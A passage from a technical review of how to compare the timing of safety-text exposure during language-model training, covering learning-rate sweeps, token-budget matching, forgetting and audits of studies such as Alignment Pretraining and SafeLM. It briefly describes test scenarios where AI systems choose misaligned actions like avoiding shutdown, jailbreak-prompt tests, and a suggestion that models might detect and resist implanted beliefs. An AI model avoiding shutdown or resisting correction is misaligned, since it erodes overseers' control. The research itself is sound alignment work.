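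The last option is to run each arm at several learning rates instead of a common one, then compare the arms at their best settings or across all settings. Watts and colleagues compared their pretrained models across all settings. They fine-tuned each model at rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, using more than 3,500 runs in total, and plotted the loss on the new data against the loss on pretraining text. For each model, they kept the settings that no other setting beat on both losses. These settings form a trade-off curve, so the models can be compared without choosing a single rate.

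For safety text, the plot could show the behaviour the text is meant to instill on one axis and the model's general ability on the other. If the early arm's curve is better everywhere, no learning rate in the sweep would have let the late arm match it. If the curves cross, the better timing depends on how much general ability the developer will give up.

Comparing only each arm's best learning rate takes less judgement about curves, but the experimenter has to decide what counts as best before seeing the results. They also have to try the same number of rates in every arm, because an arm with more attempts is more likely to get a lucky score. If an arm does best at the highest or lowest rate tried, its sweep isn't wide enough.

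A learning-rate sweep shows how well each timing can work with a well-chosen rate, but the arms may run at different rates and can still differ in gap, optimizer state and the amount of training before the window. Early arms will also tend to get less tuning than late ones, because late windows can reuse one checkpoint for every rate, while an arm that starts from scratch needs a full run for each. Tice and colleagues report 20,000 GPU hours for one model, so trying five rates from scratch would take 100,000. Some of any advantage for late exposure may come from this difference in tuning.

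## Token budget: what "the same amount of data" can mean

Two arms can train on their target data at the same learning rate and still receive very different amounts of it, so researchers often give every arm "the same token budget". That phrase can refer to any of five quantities, and fixing some of them usually changes the others.

### The five quantities

- The total run length $N$ is the number of tokens the model trains on before the test.
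- The dose $D$ is the number of target-data tokens, repeats included.
- The concentration $c$ is the share of the window's tokens that are target data.
- The number of repeats $r$ is how often the model sees each target document.
- The displaced text is whatever the model would have trained on if the target data had not taken its place.

If $w$ is the length of the window, $u$ the number of distinct target tokens and $G$ the amount of other text, then

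$$D = c\,w, \qquad D = r\,u, \qquad N = D + G.$$

Most of the difficulty comes from the first equation. If two arms have windows of different lengths, they can match in dose or in concentration, but not both.

Suppose a team has 1B tokens of safety text and plans a run of 100B tokens. The table compares spreading the text over the whole run with four ways of placing it late.

| Arm | Window | Dose | Concentration | Distinct tokens × repeats | Other text | Total |
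|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over the run | 100B | 1B | 1% | 1B × 1 | 99B | 100B |
| Late, same dose | last 10B | 1B | 10% | 1B × 1 | 99B | 100B |
| Late, same concentration | last 10B | 0.1B | 1% | 0.1B × 1 | 99.9B | 100B |
| Late, small corpus repeated | last 10B | 1B | 10% | 0.1B × 10 | 99B | 100B |
| Added after the run | 2B extra | 1B | 50% | 1B × 1 | 101B | 102B |

Each late arm matches the first arm on at least one of the five quantities but not on all of them, so a paper could truthfully call any late arm budget-matched. All five quantities match when the windows have the same length, as in the two 100B-token runs with 1B blocks of pure safety text. But most safety experiments compare text spread through a whole run with text concentrated at its end.

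Repeats matter because a model tends to learn less from a document each time it sees it again. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that repeated passes over a small corpus soon give diminishing returns, and proposes using the compute to generate new text from the same documents instead. So the model probably learns less from the fourth arm's 1B tokens than from the second arm's 1B. It is also less clear what counts as a repeat in a synthetic corpus. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents showing aligned behaviour for each of 2,671 test scenarios. The documents are distinct, but the model sees each scenario many times.

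Keeping the run length fixed can introduce repeated data, as it did for their filtered model. A blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining data because it discussed AI, and the team replaced it by resampling the remaining documents. The filtered model therefore trained on 500B tokens, like the baseline, but only 453.5B of them were distinct. It differs from the baseline both in training on little text about AI and in repeating 46.5B tokens of other text.

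Differences in total run length can confound an otherwise carefully matched comparison. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) applied one midtraining recipe, with the same dose and concentration, to a 3-billion-parameter model from IBM's Granite family at three points: after an intermediate phase of pretraining, after a late phase, and after a further stage that extended the model's context length. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, the three models scored 9.4, 10.0 and 23.6. This large gap may not be a timing effect, because the models also differed in how much pretraining they had received. The final base model scored 16.1 without midtraining, higher than both models that were midtrained earlier. Runwal and colleagues warn that the later checkpoint may be a stronger starting point.

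### An audit of *Alignment Pretraining*

The best-known stage comparison for safety text is by Tice and colleagues. Their test uses scenarios where an AI system must choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would benefit it, such as avoiding shutdown. The score is the share of misaligned choices. They wrote synthetic documents about 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles and held out another 1,503, drawn from textbooks, to test whether the effect generalizes. The figures below are for the article scenarios unless stated otherwise.

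Three arms received documents in which AI systems behave well. The end-to-end arm got them throughout pretraining and midtraining, and the midtraining arm got them only in the last 50B tokens. The third arm had ordinary pretraining and midtraining, followed by 1B tokens of continued pretraining, half synthetic documents and half replayed midtraining text.

| | End-to-end | Midtraining | Continued pretraining |
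|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | about 5.5B | about 0.5B | 0.5B |
| Window | all 550B | last 50B | 1B extra |
| Concentration | about 1% | about 1% | 50% |
| Learning rate in the window (cosine) | $3\times10^{-4}$ to $1.2\times10^{-5}$, then $2.25\times10^{-4}$ to 0 | $2.25\times10^{-4}$ to 0 | $2.25\times10^{-4}$ to 0 |
| Average distance of a synthetic token from the end of base training | about 275B | about 25B | about 0.5B |
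| Misaligned answers, base model (baseline 44.7%) | 9.2% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| Misaligned answers after post-training (baseline 34.9%) | 13.2% | 24.2% | 15.2% |

No two arms match on everything. The end-to-end arm has eleven times the dose of the others, or about fifteen times if tokens are weighted by learning rate. The midtraining and continued-pretraining arms have the same dose, documents and peak learning rate, but the synthetic documents are fifty times as concentrated in continued pretraining. With about 4.2 million tokens per batch, each step included roughly 57 synthetic documents in midtraining and roughly 2,850 in continued pretraining.

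The token-budget audit strengthens the claim that late insertion works. Half a billion tokens at the very end reduced misaligned answers from 44.7% to 0.9% before post-training and from 34.9% to 15.2% after it. The late arm had the smaller dose, so matching the doses could hardly weaken this conclusion. A team with a finished base model can act on this result.

Among the base models, the arm with the most synthetic text did worst (9.2%, against 6.0% and 0.9% for the later arms), so a bigger dose can't explain why the later arms did better. Recency could, because the synthetic text sits closer to the end of training in each successive arm. Concentration could explain only the drop from 6.0% to 0.9%, because it is about 1% in both of the first two arms.

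These results don't support the claim that exposure throughout training produces the best post-trained model because it starts early. The end-to-end arm scored better than continued pretraining, 13.2% against 15.2%, but it had eleven times the dose. Its lead is also small, and the standard errors are 1.5 and 0.7 points. Those errors come from rewording the prompts, not from repeating the training, which was too expensive. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the two arms scored 9.3% and 9.4%. When the team repeated the comparison on the filtered corpus without that prompt, continued pretraining did better, 11.9% against 15.6%. I would call the two arms tied.

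*Alignment midtraining for animals* nevertheless cites the work as evidence that placing such data near the end of training is somewhat less effective. The comparison can't support that inference, because the models that got the data late also got less of it, and among the base models, those that got it late did better.

The midtraining and continued-pretraining arms are the most informative pair because their doses match. After post-training they scored 24.2% and 15.2%, a gap well outside the prompt-to-prompt error, so something other than dose produced it. It could be concentration, the shorter distance to the end of training, or the additional 1B tokens at a renewed learning rate. Only the continued-pretraining arm received those tokens, and no baseline went through the same stage on neutral text.

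Such neutral text is called a control corpus. One arm gets it in place of the same amount of target data. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* midtrains its control models on unrelated documents from an ordinary pretraining mixture, using the same number of tokens as in the other arms, so the extra training alone can't explain a difference between arms.

A larger dose of the same data may not push a model further in the same direction, as the arms with documents about misaligned AI systems suggest. After post-training, the midtraining and continued-pretraining versions gave 44.6% and 45.7% misaligned answers, clearly worse than the baseline's 34.9%. The end-to-end version, with eleven times as much of this text, gave 26.9%, better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They also saw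 the end-to-end model's misalignment drop sharply during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of misaligned documents had not changed, and they found no obvious configuration error. Midtraining also introduced multiple-choice questions and a longer context, so the drop may have more to do with the test format than with the model's values. Each arm had only one training run, so it is hard to conclude more.

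The main runs missing from the design are an end-to-end arm with only 0.5B synthetic tokens (a concentration of 0.09%) and a midtraining arm with 5.5B (11%). Adding them would let an experimenter compare early and late placement at both token counts.

### When a later start also means a smaller dose

The other common design fixes the total run length and varies only when the intervention begins, letting it continue to the end. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an early version in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, training models of 124 million parameters on 3.32B tokens each. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line, and a special marker in front of it recorded whether it was good or bad, so that a user could later prompt the model with the "good" marker. One model had the markers for the whole run, while others trained on plain text and got the markers only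 for the last 1.6B or 330M tokens. This is a better match than most because the run length was equal and the markers displaced almost no text, but the amount of marked text fell from 3.32B to 1.6B to 0.33B tokens. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with markers throughout. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), reports that in tests with adversarial prompts, markers throughout always beat markers in the last 330M tokens and tended to beat markers in the last 1.6B. Later work has mostly changed the data instead of labelling it. SafeLM (2025) combined filtering, rewritten versions of unsafe documents, refusal examples and a marker for harmful text, and most of the recent timing experiments use synthetic documents.

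Sam and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600B tokens and started SafeLM's interventions at 0%, 20% or 60% of the run. Before the interventions started, the models trained only on text that had passed a safety filter. Afterwards, the mix also included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which a harmful request meets a refusal, and harmful pages with a warning marker inserted at scattered points. A fourth model trained on safe-only text throughout.

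Each model was tested with two decoding methods. Standard decoding samples the next token from the ten most likely. SafeBeam, from the SafeLM work, tracks ten candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning marker, so it works only if the model has learned what the marker means.

The paper's January 2026 abstract stated that introducing the interventions earlier generally yields more robust models, but the second version, from February, reports that the best start depends on the decoding method. The January results already suggested this. Under standard decoding, the 20% and 60% starts gave the safest base models and the safest instruction-tuned models, and 20% was best after harmless fine-tuning on math problems. Under SafeBeam, a start at 0% was best at all three stages. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026) still cites the paper for the finding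 that earlier safety interventions produce more robust models.

Either result could be an effect of the amount of intervention data rather than its timing, because when the intervention always runs to the end of training, a later start means less of it. The 0%, 20% and 60% arms trained on the intervention mix for 600B, 480B and 240B tokens. Sam and colleagues acknowledge in the first version that they did not equalize the amounts. In the second, they argue that quantity cannot explain the effect, because safety rises and then falls as the start moves later, whereas the amount of intervention data only falls.

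The reply is right about one thing. If more safety text always helped and nothing else mattered, the 0% arm would have to win, and under standard decoding it didn't. But the reply excludes only that one kind of quantity effect. A later start also moves the average exposure closer to the end of training. With a start at fraction $s$ of the run, the dose is proportional to $1-s$ and the average intervention token sits at $(1+s)/2$. Suppose, purely for illustration, that safety is proportional to the square root of the dose times that average position:

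| Start | Dose (share of the run) | Average position | $\sqrt{\text{dose}}\times\text{position}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0 | – | 0 |

The best start is in the middle, although the formula gives the model's maturity no role at all.

This explanation works only if early safety text weakens the effect of later safety text. If every safety document helped independently of the others, the 0% arm would still do better, because it trains on the same kind of mix as the 20% arm from the 20% mark onwards and has seen more safety text before then. The assumption is plausible, since a model that already predicts refusals well has little left to learn from the next one, and the arm that starts late gets its largest safety updates near the end. Nobody has tested whether this happened here.

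Even without a recency effect, a medium dose can also work best if the benefit of the refusals levels off while the damage from the harmful material keeps growing. The interventions expose the model to harmful subjects, whereas it would otherwise have seen only safe text. The displaced text also differs between arms, because an arm that starts later has had more safe-only training.

The reply mostly doesn't apply to the SafeBeam results. The 0% arm usually did best there, as a plain dose effect predicts, since a model that has seen more marked documents should recognize the marker better. A dose effect also predicts the result from the models' internal activations, where a simple classifier separated safe from harmful text more cleanly the earlier the interventions began. The exception is a test with automatically optimized jailbreak prompts, in which SafeBeam worked better for the 20% and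 60% starts than for 0%.

To isolate the effect of timing, the arms would need equal doses, which could be done by giving the 0% arm a more dilute mix. Another option is to shrink the window at a fixed checkpoint, which changes the dose without moving the start.

### How quickly a larger dose stops helping

The effect of an unmatched dose depends on where the arms fall on the dose-response curve. An elevenfold difference may be harmless where the curve has flattened, but a twofold difference on the steep part can hide any effect of timing.

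The midtraining budget sweep by Runwal and colleagues shows a curve that flattens as the token budget grows. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter Granite model on a mixture of math, code and general text, and changed only the number of tokens. Concentration therefore stayed constant, while the dose, the window and the total run length grew together.

| Midtraining tokens | Math average | Code average | Graduate-level science questions |
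|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 1.3 | 21.6 |
| 10.5B | 40.2 | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| 15.7B | 42.1 | 9.0 | 23.1 |
| 26.2B | 42.2 | 8.7 | 19.2 |
| 31.5B | 42.4 | 7.6 | 21.4 |

The first 10.5B tokens produced 86% of the total gain in math. Tripling the budget to 31.5B added only 2.2 points in math and lowered the code score by 2.0 points, so which budget is better depends on the benchmark. The effect on code rose and then fell as the budget grew, while the science scores show no trend. Two arms of a stage-order comparison that received 16B and 31B tokens of this mixture would be nearly matched on math and somewhat mismatched on code.

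The effect of safety text may flatten in the same way. Tice and colleagues tested their models every 8.4B tokens during midtraining and found that misalignment rates usually reached their final level early in the stage. At a concentration of 1%, the first checkpoint comes after only about 84 million synthetic tokens, so they suggest that far less data might have been enough. If that holds, the late arms' 0.5B dose was already on the flat part of the curve, and the elevenfold difference in dose from the end-to-end arm matters less than it appears to. But this flattening was measured late in training. The effect of early text has to persist through hundreds of billions of later tokens, and it could level off at a much larger dose, so a dose sweep at one stage can't replace a sweep at another.

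The effect of a given token budget also depends on model size. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, midtraining on 1M, 5M or 50M tokens had no effect on the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. A stage-order comparison on that model at those doses would show no difference between early and late training, so it couldn't be used to judge whether timing matters.

The same paper gives a reason not to add up tokens across stages. In its main task, a model chooses which ship to send on a trading run. The researchers midtrained one model on documents about following a charter of rules, using 190 million tokens, and another on documents about maximizing profit. They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 examples in which the two motives lead to the same choice. When the motives later came into conflict, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the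 fine-tuning examples with ones that favored profit cut that rate to 13%. In the opposite arrangement, the profit-trained model's rate of choosing profit fell from 92% to 46%. Across three models and a wide range of midtraining amounts, the make-up of the fine-tuning data affected behavior more than the amount of midtraining did.

The fine-tuning examples differed from the midtraining data in that they came last, had the format of the test, and showed the choice directly. A token of fine-tuning therefore isn't interchangeable with a token of midtraining, so an experimenter who wanted to split a fixed amount of data between the stages would have to decide what "fixed" means.

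Even within one stage, the same number of tokens can have different effects depending on their content. The charter had seven clauses, two of which never came up in the fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced midtraining documents that showed a model obeying those two clauses with the same number of tokens describing such obedience in general terms. Midtraining then improved adherence to the two clauses by less in both models they tried. Tice and colleagues saw something similar when they swapped their scenario-based documents for stories about virtuous AI characters. The stories also made up 1 to 2% of midtraining but helped much less, possibly because many of their tokens describe plot and scenery. A stage-order comparison should therefore draw the text for every arm from the same pool, and any subset given to a late arm should be random.

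### Putting reinforcement learning on the same scale

Token budgets are also hard to match for reinforcement learning, because the model writes most of the text it trains on. In the usual setup, the model produces several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Counting only the problems would make this stage look tiny, and even counting every token in the answers would leave out the computation used to generate them.

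Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, convert the stage into supervised tokens by its computing cost. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on the hardware. For a model with $P$ parameters, ordinary training costs about $6P$ operations per token: $2P$ for the forward pass, which computes the predictions, and $4P$ for the backward pass, which computes the gradient. A token in reinforcement learning costs more:

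- Writing the answer takes a forward pass, $2P$.
- Many methods also run the answer through a frozen reference model, to keep the trained model from drifting too far from it. That is another forward pass, $2P$.
- The update takes a forward and a backward pass, $6P$.

The total is $8P$ without the reference model and $10P$ with it. Dividing by $6P$ gives the cost in supervised tokens. For $N_p$ problems with $k$ answers each and a length of $L$ tokens for problem and answer together,

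$$T_{\text{RL}} = \left(\tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{\gamma}{3}\right) N_p\, k\, L,$$

where $\gamma$ is 1 if there is a reference model and 0 if not. Zhang and colleagues use a reference model, six answers per problem and a length of 2,048 tokens. Fifty steps with 1,024 problems each then come to $\tfrac{5}{3}\times 51{,}200\times 6\times 2{,}048$, or about 1.05B supervised tokens.

Using this exchange rate, they split a fixed budget between midtraining and reinforcement learning in five ways, with models of 100 million parameters and synthetic arithmetic word problems. First-try accuracy was best with 20% reinforcement learning on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, and with 80% on much harder problems. Both results held at every total budget from about 1B to 20B tokens.

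The main text describes the two extreme arms as 1B midtraining tokens and 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but by the formula 100 steps use 2.1B tokens. The appendix pairs the 100 steps with 2.1B midtraining tokens, which matches the formula. The formula always assumes the maximum length of 2,048 tokens, so it overstates how many tokens reinforcement learning uses if the answers are shorter.

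A bigger limitation is that the formula equates the amount of computation, not how much the model changes. These experiments used a peak learning rate of $10^{-4}$ for midtraining and $10^{-6}$ for reinforcement learning. Runwal and colleagues compared the two stages in their own, larger models and found that midtraining altered more than 90% of the parameters and reinforcement learning about 5%. The overall change from midtraining was 370 to 580 times larger.

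The conversion is useful to a developer deciding how to spend a fixed amount of compute, but it is a poor measure of the gap in a stage-order comparison. Suppose safety text is followed by 1B tokens of ordinary midtraining in one arm, and by reinforcement learning that converts to 1B tokens in another. The two gaps are equal under the formula, but the midtraining will probably change the parameters far more. Reporting such a gap in each stage's own units, with the learning rates, would be safer than giving a single converted total.

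## Recency: how much is forgotten between exposure and test

Training after an exposure window can erase most of what a model learned in it, so two arms with the same learning rate and the same dose can still end with very different results. Measuring this forgetting requires recording both the step $s$ at which the model saw the data and the step $t$ at which it was tested. Each pair of steps gives one number, the effect at step $t$ of data seen at step $s$. These numbers form a table with a row for each $s$ and a column for each $t$. Each row shows how the effect of one exposure fades. The last column shows how much of every exposure remains in the finished model, and most stage-order comparisons measure two or three cells of that column.

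### Filling the table from saved checkpoints

The direct way to fill a cell is to train the model again without the data and compare, but doing this for thousands of batches would take too much compute. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, instead use text that the model never trained on to estimate how it would have performed without the data. Their method, difference-in-differences, comes from econometrics. An economist might use it to judge a new wage law by comparing the change in employment where the law applies with the change in a similar region where it doesn't.

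Here the outcome $\bar Y_t$ is the average log-likelihood that the model at step $t$ gives to a set of text sequences, so a higher number means better prediction. The estimated effect at step $t$ of training on a batch at step $s$ is

$$\hat M_{s,t} = \left(\bar Y_t^{\text{seen}} - \bar Y_{s-1}^{\text{seen}}\right) - \left(\bar Y_t^{\text{held out}} - \bar Y_{s-1}^{\text{held out}}\right).$$

The first bracket is how much the model has improved on the batch since just before it trained on it. Part of that improvement would have happened anyway, because the model was getting better at text in general. The second bracket is an estimate of that part, based on the held-out text.

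Suppose a model trains on some sequences between steps 29,000 and 30,000, and these are its average log-likelihoods (invented numbers, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms):

| | Step 29,000 | Step 30,000 | Step 95,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences it trained on | −4,620 | −4,570 | −4,400 |
| Held-out sequences | −4,640 | −4,632 | −4,432 |

Just after the exposure, the effect is $50 - 8 = 42$ nats. At step 95,000 it is $220 - 208 = 12$ nats, so 29% of the effect is left. Comparing the two rows directly at step 95,000 would give 32 nats, because the trained sequences were 20 nats easier to begin with.

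The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that without training on the batch, its sequences would have improved by as much on average as the held-out ones did. The second, no anticipation, is that training on the batch has no effect before it happens. Parallel trends is a weaker requirement than drawing both sets from the same distribution, since the two sets may differ in difficulty as long as they would otherwise improve at the same pace. But parallel trends could easily fail for safety text. If the held-out set is ordinary web text, and the model is improving faster on documents about AI than on web pages, the estimate would wrongly include that difference as an effect of exposure. So the held-out set should come from the same source as the target data. Near-copies of a document earlier in training would violate no anticipation, which is partly why Lesci and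 colleagues used models trained on deduplicated text.

### What the Pythia models retain

Pythia is a suite of open models released with their training data in its original order and checkpoints from every 1,000 steps. Lesci and colleagues could therefore fill the table without training any models. They analyzed six models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, over the first 95,000 of 143,000 steps, when the models saw each document once. They sampled 100 sequences for every 1,000 steps and used 2,000 validation sequences as the held-out set.

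The immediate effect, measured at the first checkpoint after the exposure, was strongest early in training and fell along with the cosine learning rate. The effect then faded, levelling off after about 25,000 steps. More of it remained in larger models, and the method detected no lasting effect in the 70-million-parameter model. In the last column of the table, many batches no longer had a statistically significant effect, and the most recent batches had the largest effects.

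Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains both patterns, since a higher rate strengthens the mark of new text and erases more of the old. This is plausible, but it isn't needed to explain why the last batches did best, since they also had the least training after them. On a 143,000-step cosine, the rate at step 95,000 is still at least a quarter of its peak. (The best-retained data is also not always the last, as the re-evaluation curves of Bergsma and colleagues showed.)

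The curve might level off at a different point for text from later in the run. Each point on the curve averages over all batches with a given gap, and in a run of 95,000 steps, a gap of 60,000 can only come from batches seen in the first 35,000. The long-gap end of the curve therefore describes text that the model was trained on at high learning rates.

The Pythia developers, Biderman and colleagues, had earlier found that a sequence's position in training made no difference to whether the models memorized it. Lesci and colleagues suspect that their own results differ because the two studies used different metrics and statistical methods. Their appendix gives some support to the metrics explanation. When they replaced log-likelihood with the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, most of the immediate effect in the 410-million-parameter model disappeared, because a small rise in a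 token's probability rarely changes the model's top guess. Position could therefore affect the probability a model assigns to a text without affecting whether the model can recite it.

### A randomized version with a twin run

A more recent experiment uses random assignment instead of the two assumptions. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested whether one can tell from a model that it trained on a particular document. They repeated the 50B-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The learning rate falls linearly to zero during this stage. They used the same data in the same order as the official run but replaced 0.2% of the text chunks with their own documents, so the official run served as a control without those documents. They paired documents of similar length and difficulty from the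 same source and flipped a coin to decide which one of each pair to insert.

Their main analysis covers 4,832 such pairs, each with one document that the model saw exactly once. At the end of the stage, the inserted documents had a log-likelihood 0.0221 nats per token higher than their partners, relative to the twin. Insertion position hardly mattered. Over the first 90% of the stage, the final effect rose by only 0.00036 for every 1,000 updates of delay. This evidence alone would suggest that the model does not forget.

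Results from the 24 intermediate checkpoints contradict that. The effect was zero until the model trained on a document, which directly supports the no-anticipation assumption. It then jumped and decayed.

| Document inserted | Peak effect (nats per token) | Share left at the end | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

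The initial effect of early documents was about four times as strong as that of late documents, but later training erased about four fifths of it. Most of the late documents' weaker effect survived, so the two differences cancel almost exactly. They correspond to the two factors in the weights $c_i$ of the learning-rate section: how strongly a batch changes the model, and how much of that change remains at the end of the run. On average, the first checkpoint came 495 updates after an insertion, so the true peaks were higher and the surviving shares are upper limits.

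Banaei and colleagues warn that the cancellation is specific to this schedule. Bergsma and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by working out what schedule would make a model retain every part of a pretraining run equally well. They find that the learning rate would have to fall very quickly, as a power of the step number. They also doubt that such a schedule would be desirable, since early updates become less useful as training goes on and a model probably benefits from forgetting some of them.

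Other insertion experiments show the same rise and decay in pretraining. *Hubble* (2025) trained a suite of models for studying memorization, inserting passages up to 256 times within a limited stretch of training. Memory of the passages peaked after the last copy and then declined, and models that saw them only early in training remembered them less well at the end than models that saw them only late. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers swapped in single batches at every 10% of training from 10% to 90%. The loss on each batch moved sharply just after the model saw it, then drifted back towards the level of a model that never saw it. The researchers expect the speed of forgetting to depend on model size and batch size, among other things, so the 25,000-step figure from Pythia shouldn't be assumed to hold for other models.

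In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), researchers tried to rule out the learning rate as the cause of recency. Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of chosen data from a finished model. The researchers fine-tuned models in several stages and varied which stage contained the data they would later try to remove. Models that had learned this data last were the slowest to forget it. This held across the learning-rate schedules they tried on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and at high learning rates on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. However, warmup-stable-decay and cosine schedules both finish at a low rate, so switching between them only partly tests whether the learning rate is the cause.

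### Testing at the same end point or after the same gap

In the OLMo 2 experiment, the effect of a document's timing depends on when the model is tested. Early and late documents have the same effect at the end of the stage, but early ones have four times the effect when each document is tested shortly after its insertion. Both results are correct. They differ because the first comparison matches the point of testing and the second matches the time since insertion.

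When every arm is tested at the same end point, all the models have seen the same number of tokens and completed the whole schedule, so they are equally capable apart from the effect of the target data. However, the gap between exposure and test differs. In the two 100B-token runs from the first section, 89B tokens follow the early window and 9B follow the late one. This test suits a developer with a fixed pipeline.

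Testing every arm after the same gap removes that difference, but since $s + w + g = N$, the arms must then differ in total training. With a gap of 9B tokens, the early arm would be tested at 20B tokens and the late arm at 100B, so the early model would have had a fifth of the training. It would probably write worse and follow prompts less reliably, which can change its score on a safety test for reasons unrelated to safety text. Comparing each arm with a control model from the same step, trained without the target data, corrects for the general difference in ability, but it doesn't help when a model is too weak to follow the test.

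Equal gaps in tokens don't guarantee equal forgetting either. In the example, the learning rate averages about 85% of its peak over the early arm's 9B-token gap and 4.5% over the late arm's. This is equivalent to training at the peak rate for 7.6B tokens in the early arm and 0.4B in the late arm, a nineteenfold difference. To match these totals, the experimenter would have to test the early arm less than 0.5B tokens after its window.

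Even fine-tuning at the same rate for the same number of steps can erase different amounts, depending on the state of the model. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measured how much checkpoints from different points of pretraining forgot after a fixed number of fine-tuning steps. At high fine-tuning rates, later checkpoints forgot more. For SmolLM, forgetting rose suddenly from the point in pretraining where its learning rate began to decay. The paper attributes the increased forgetting to sharpness, as Watts and colleagues did for their smaller models.

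Both tests can use the same training runs if the experimenter saves checkpoints, because the early arm passes through 20B tokens on its way to 100B. Tests that need an assistant take extra compute, since a model at 20B tokens can't hold a conversation until it has been through post-training. Each additional test point therefore adds a round of post-training per arm. That still takes much less compute than a new pretraining run, and it lets the experimenter measure a stretch of each arm's decline instead of a single point.

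### Reading the training order from a model's activations

A model can lose all memory of a text but keep some trace of when it learned it. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on six datasets in a row, with five passes through each. The datasets contained questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, split among the stages. They replaced each name with a random string such as "sjdhf" so the model couldn't use what it already knew. The data had the same form in every stage, the learning rate stayed constant and the optimizer restarted between stages, so the stages differed mainly in how much training came before and after them.

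The researchers then asked the model kinds of questions it had never trained on, such as what a given string means, and recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt. They averaged the activations for the people from each stage, and the six averages lay along one direction in the order of training, in four separate runs. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that draws one boundary through the activations, to tell people in the first stage from people in the last. The probe was right more than 90% of the time on people it was not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was about 80% with more natural aliases and more varied wording.

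Probes can pick up accidental differences, so the researchers ran several controls. Accuracy fell to 50% when the model trained on all six datasets mixed from the start, when the activations came from a model without fine-tuning, and when they shuffled the probe's labels. To check whether the probe was just detecting larger activations or a more confident model, they also trained it on subsets in which the early and late people matched on six activation statistics, and separately on subsets matched on seven statistics of the model's output. Compared with random subsets of the same size, matching made a difference at only two of the last ten token positions. The effect also appeared in Qwen models and with single-pass training.

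The direction mostly tracks how recently the model last saw a dataset. When the researchers repeated one of the earlier datasets as a seventh stage, its average moved to the "most recent" end. Tripling the training on a dataset moved its average the same way, so the direction reflects the amount of training as well as recency. After 30 further passes through all six datasets mixed together, the probe still separated the first stage from the last 63% of the time, even though the model had by then seen both equally recently.

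That is evidence of path dependence inside the network, but not that the order of training changed the model's behaviour. A linear probe can find a difference whether or not the network uses it, and a plane through the six averages captured only about 1% of the variance in the activations. In a two-stage version, further fine-tuning taught the model to report the stage in which it had learned an alias, with 80% accuracy on new aliases, so the model can access this information. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that models use it without such training, but they raise the possibility that a model could one day use it to recognize recently implanted beliefs and resist them.

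When two arms of a stage-order comparison score the same, a probe is useful because it can reveal that the finished models still differ. It can't show that either timing makes a model safer.

### Forgetting between post-training stages

Post-training usually comes between exposure and a real test, and experiments disagree about how much it erases. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a safety task, such as recognizing toxic statements or answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and a capability task, such as school science questions. They trained nine such pairs in both orders, with 2,261 examples per dataset and 100 training steps per task. In all nine pairs, the model forgot more of the first task when it was the safety task. Accuracy on the first task fell by an average of 17.9 points when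 it was the safety task and 3.8 points when it was the capability task. The largest losses, above 40 points, were on a stereotype benchmark called BBQ.

Forgetting grew with the learning rate of the second task. A higher rate on the first task reduced later forgetting for two of the three safety tasks and increased it for the other. Ung and colleagues found that the sharpness of the loss after the first task explained 85% of the variation in forgetting. Retraining on 5% of the safety data, about 113 examples, nearly restored the original accuracy, and so did five training steps with the full set. Skills that return this fast were probably still in the network, and the second task may have changed mainly which kind of answer the model gave.

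In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) found much less forgetting in the pipelines developers actually use. They compared nearly 30 pairs of released models before and after a training stage, on about 100 sets of questions. They counted the questions a model answered correctly before the stage and incorrectly after it, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. This measure is stricter than the change in average accuracy, where gains on some questions can hide losses on others.

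| | Ung and colleagues | Harmon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Later training | one small question-answering dataset | released instruction tuning, reasoning training and specialization in code or math |
| What the model could forget | a safety task it had just learned | mainly knowledge and skills from pretraining |
| Measure | drop in average accuracy | questions that turn from right to wrong, minus chance |
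| Typical result | 17.9 points lost, with pairs from 0.8 to 46.9 | mostly below 20% of questions |

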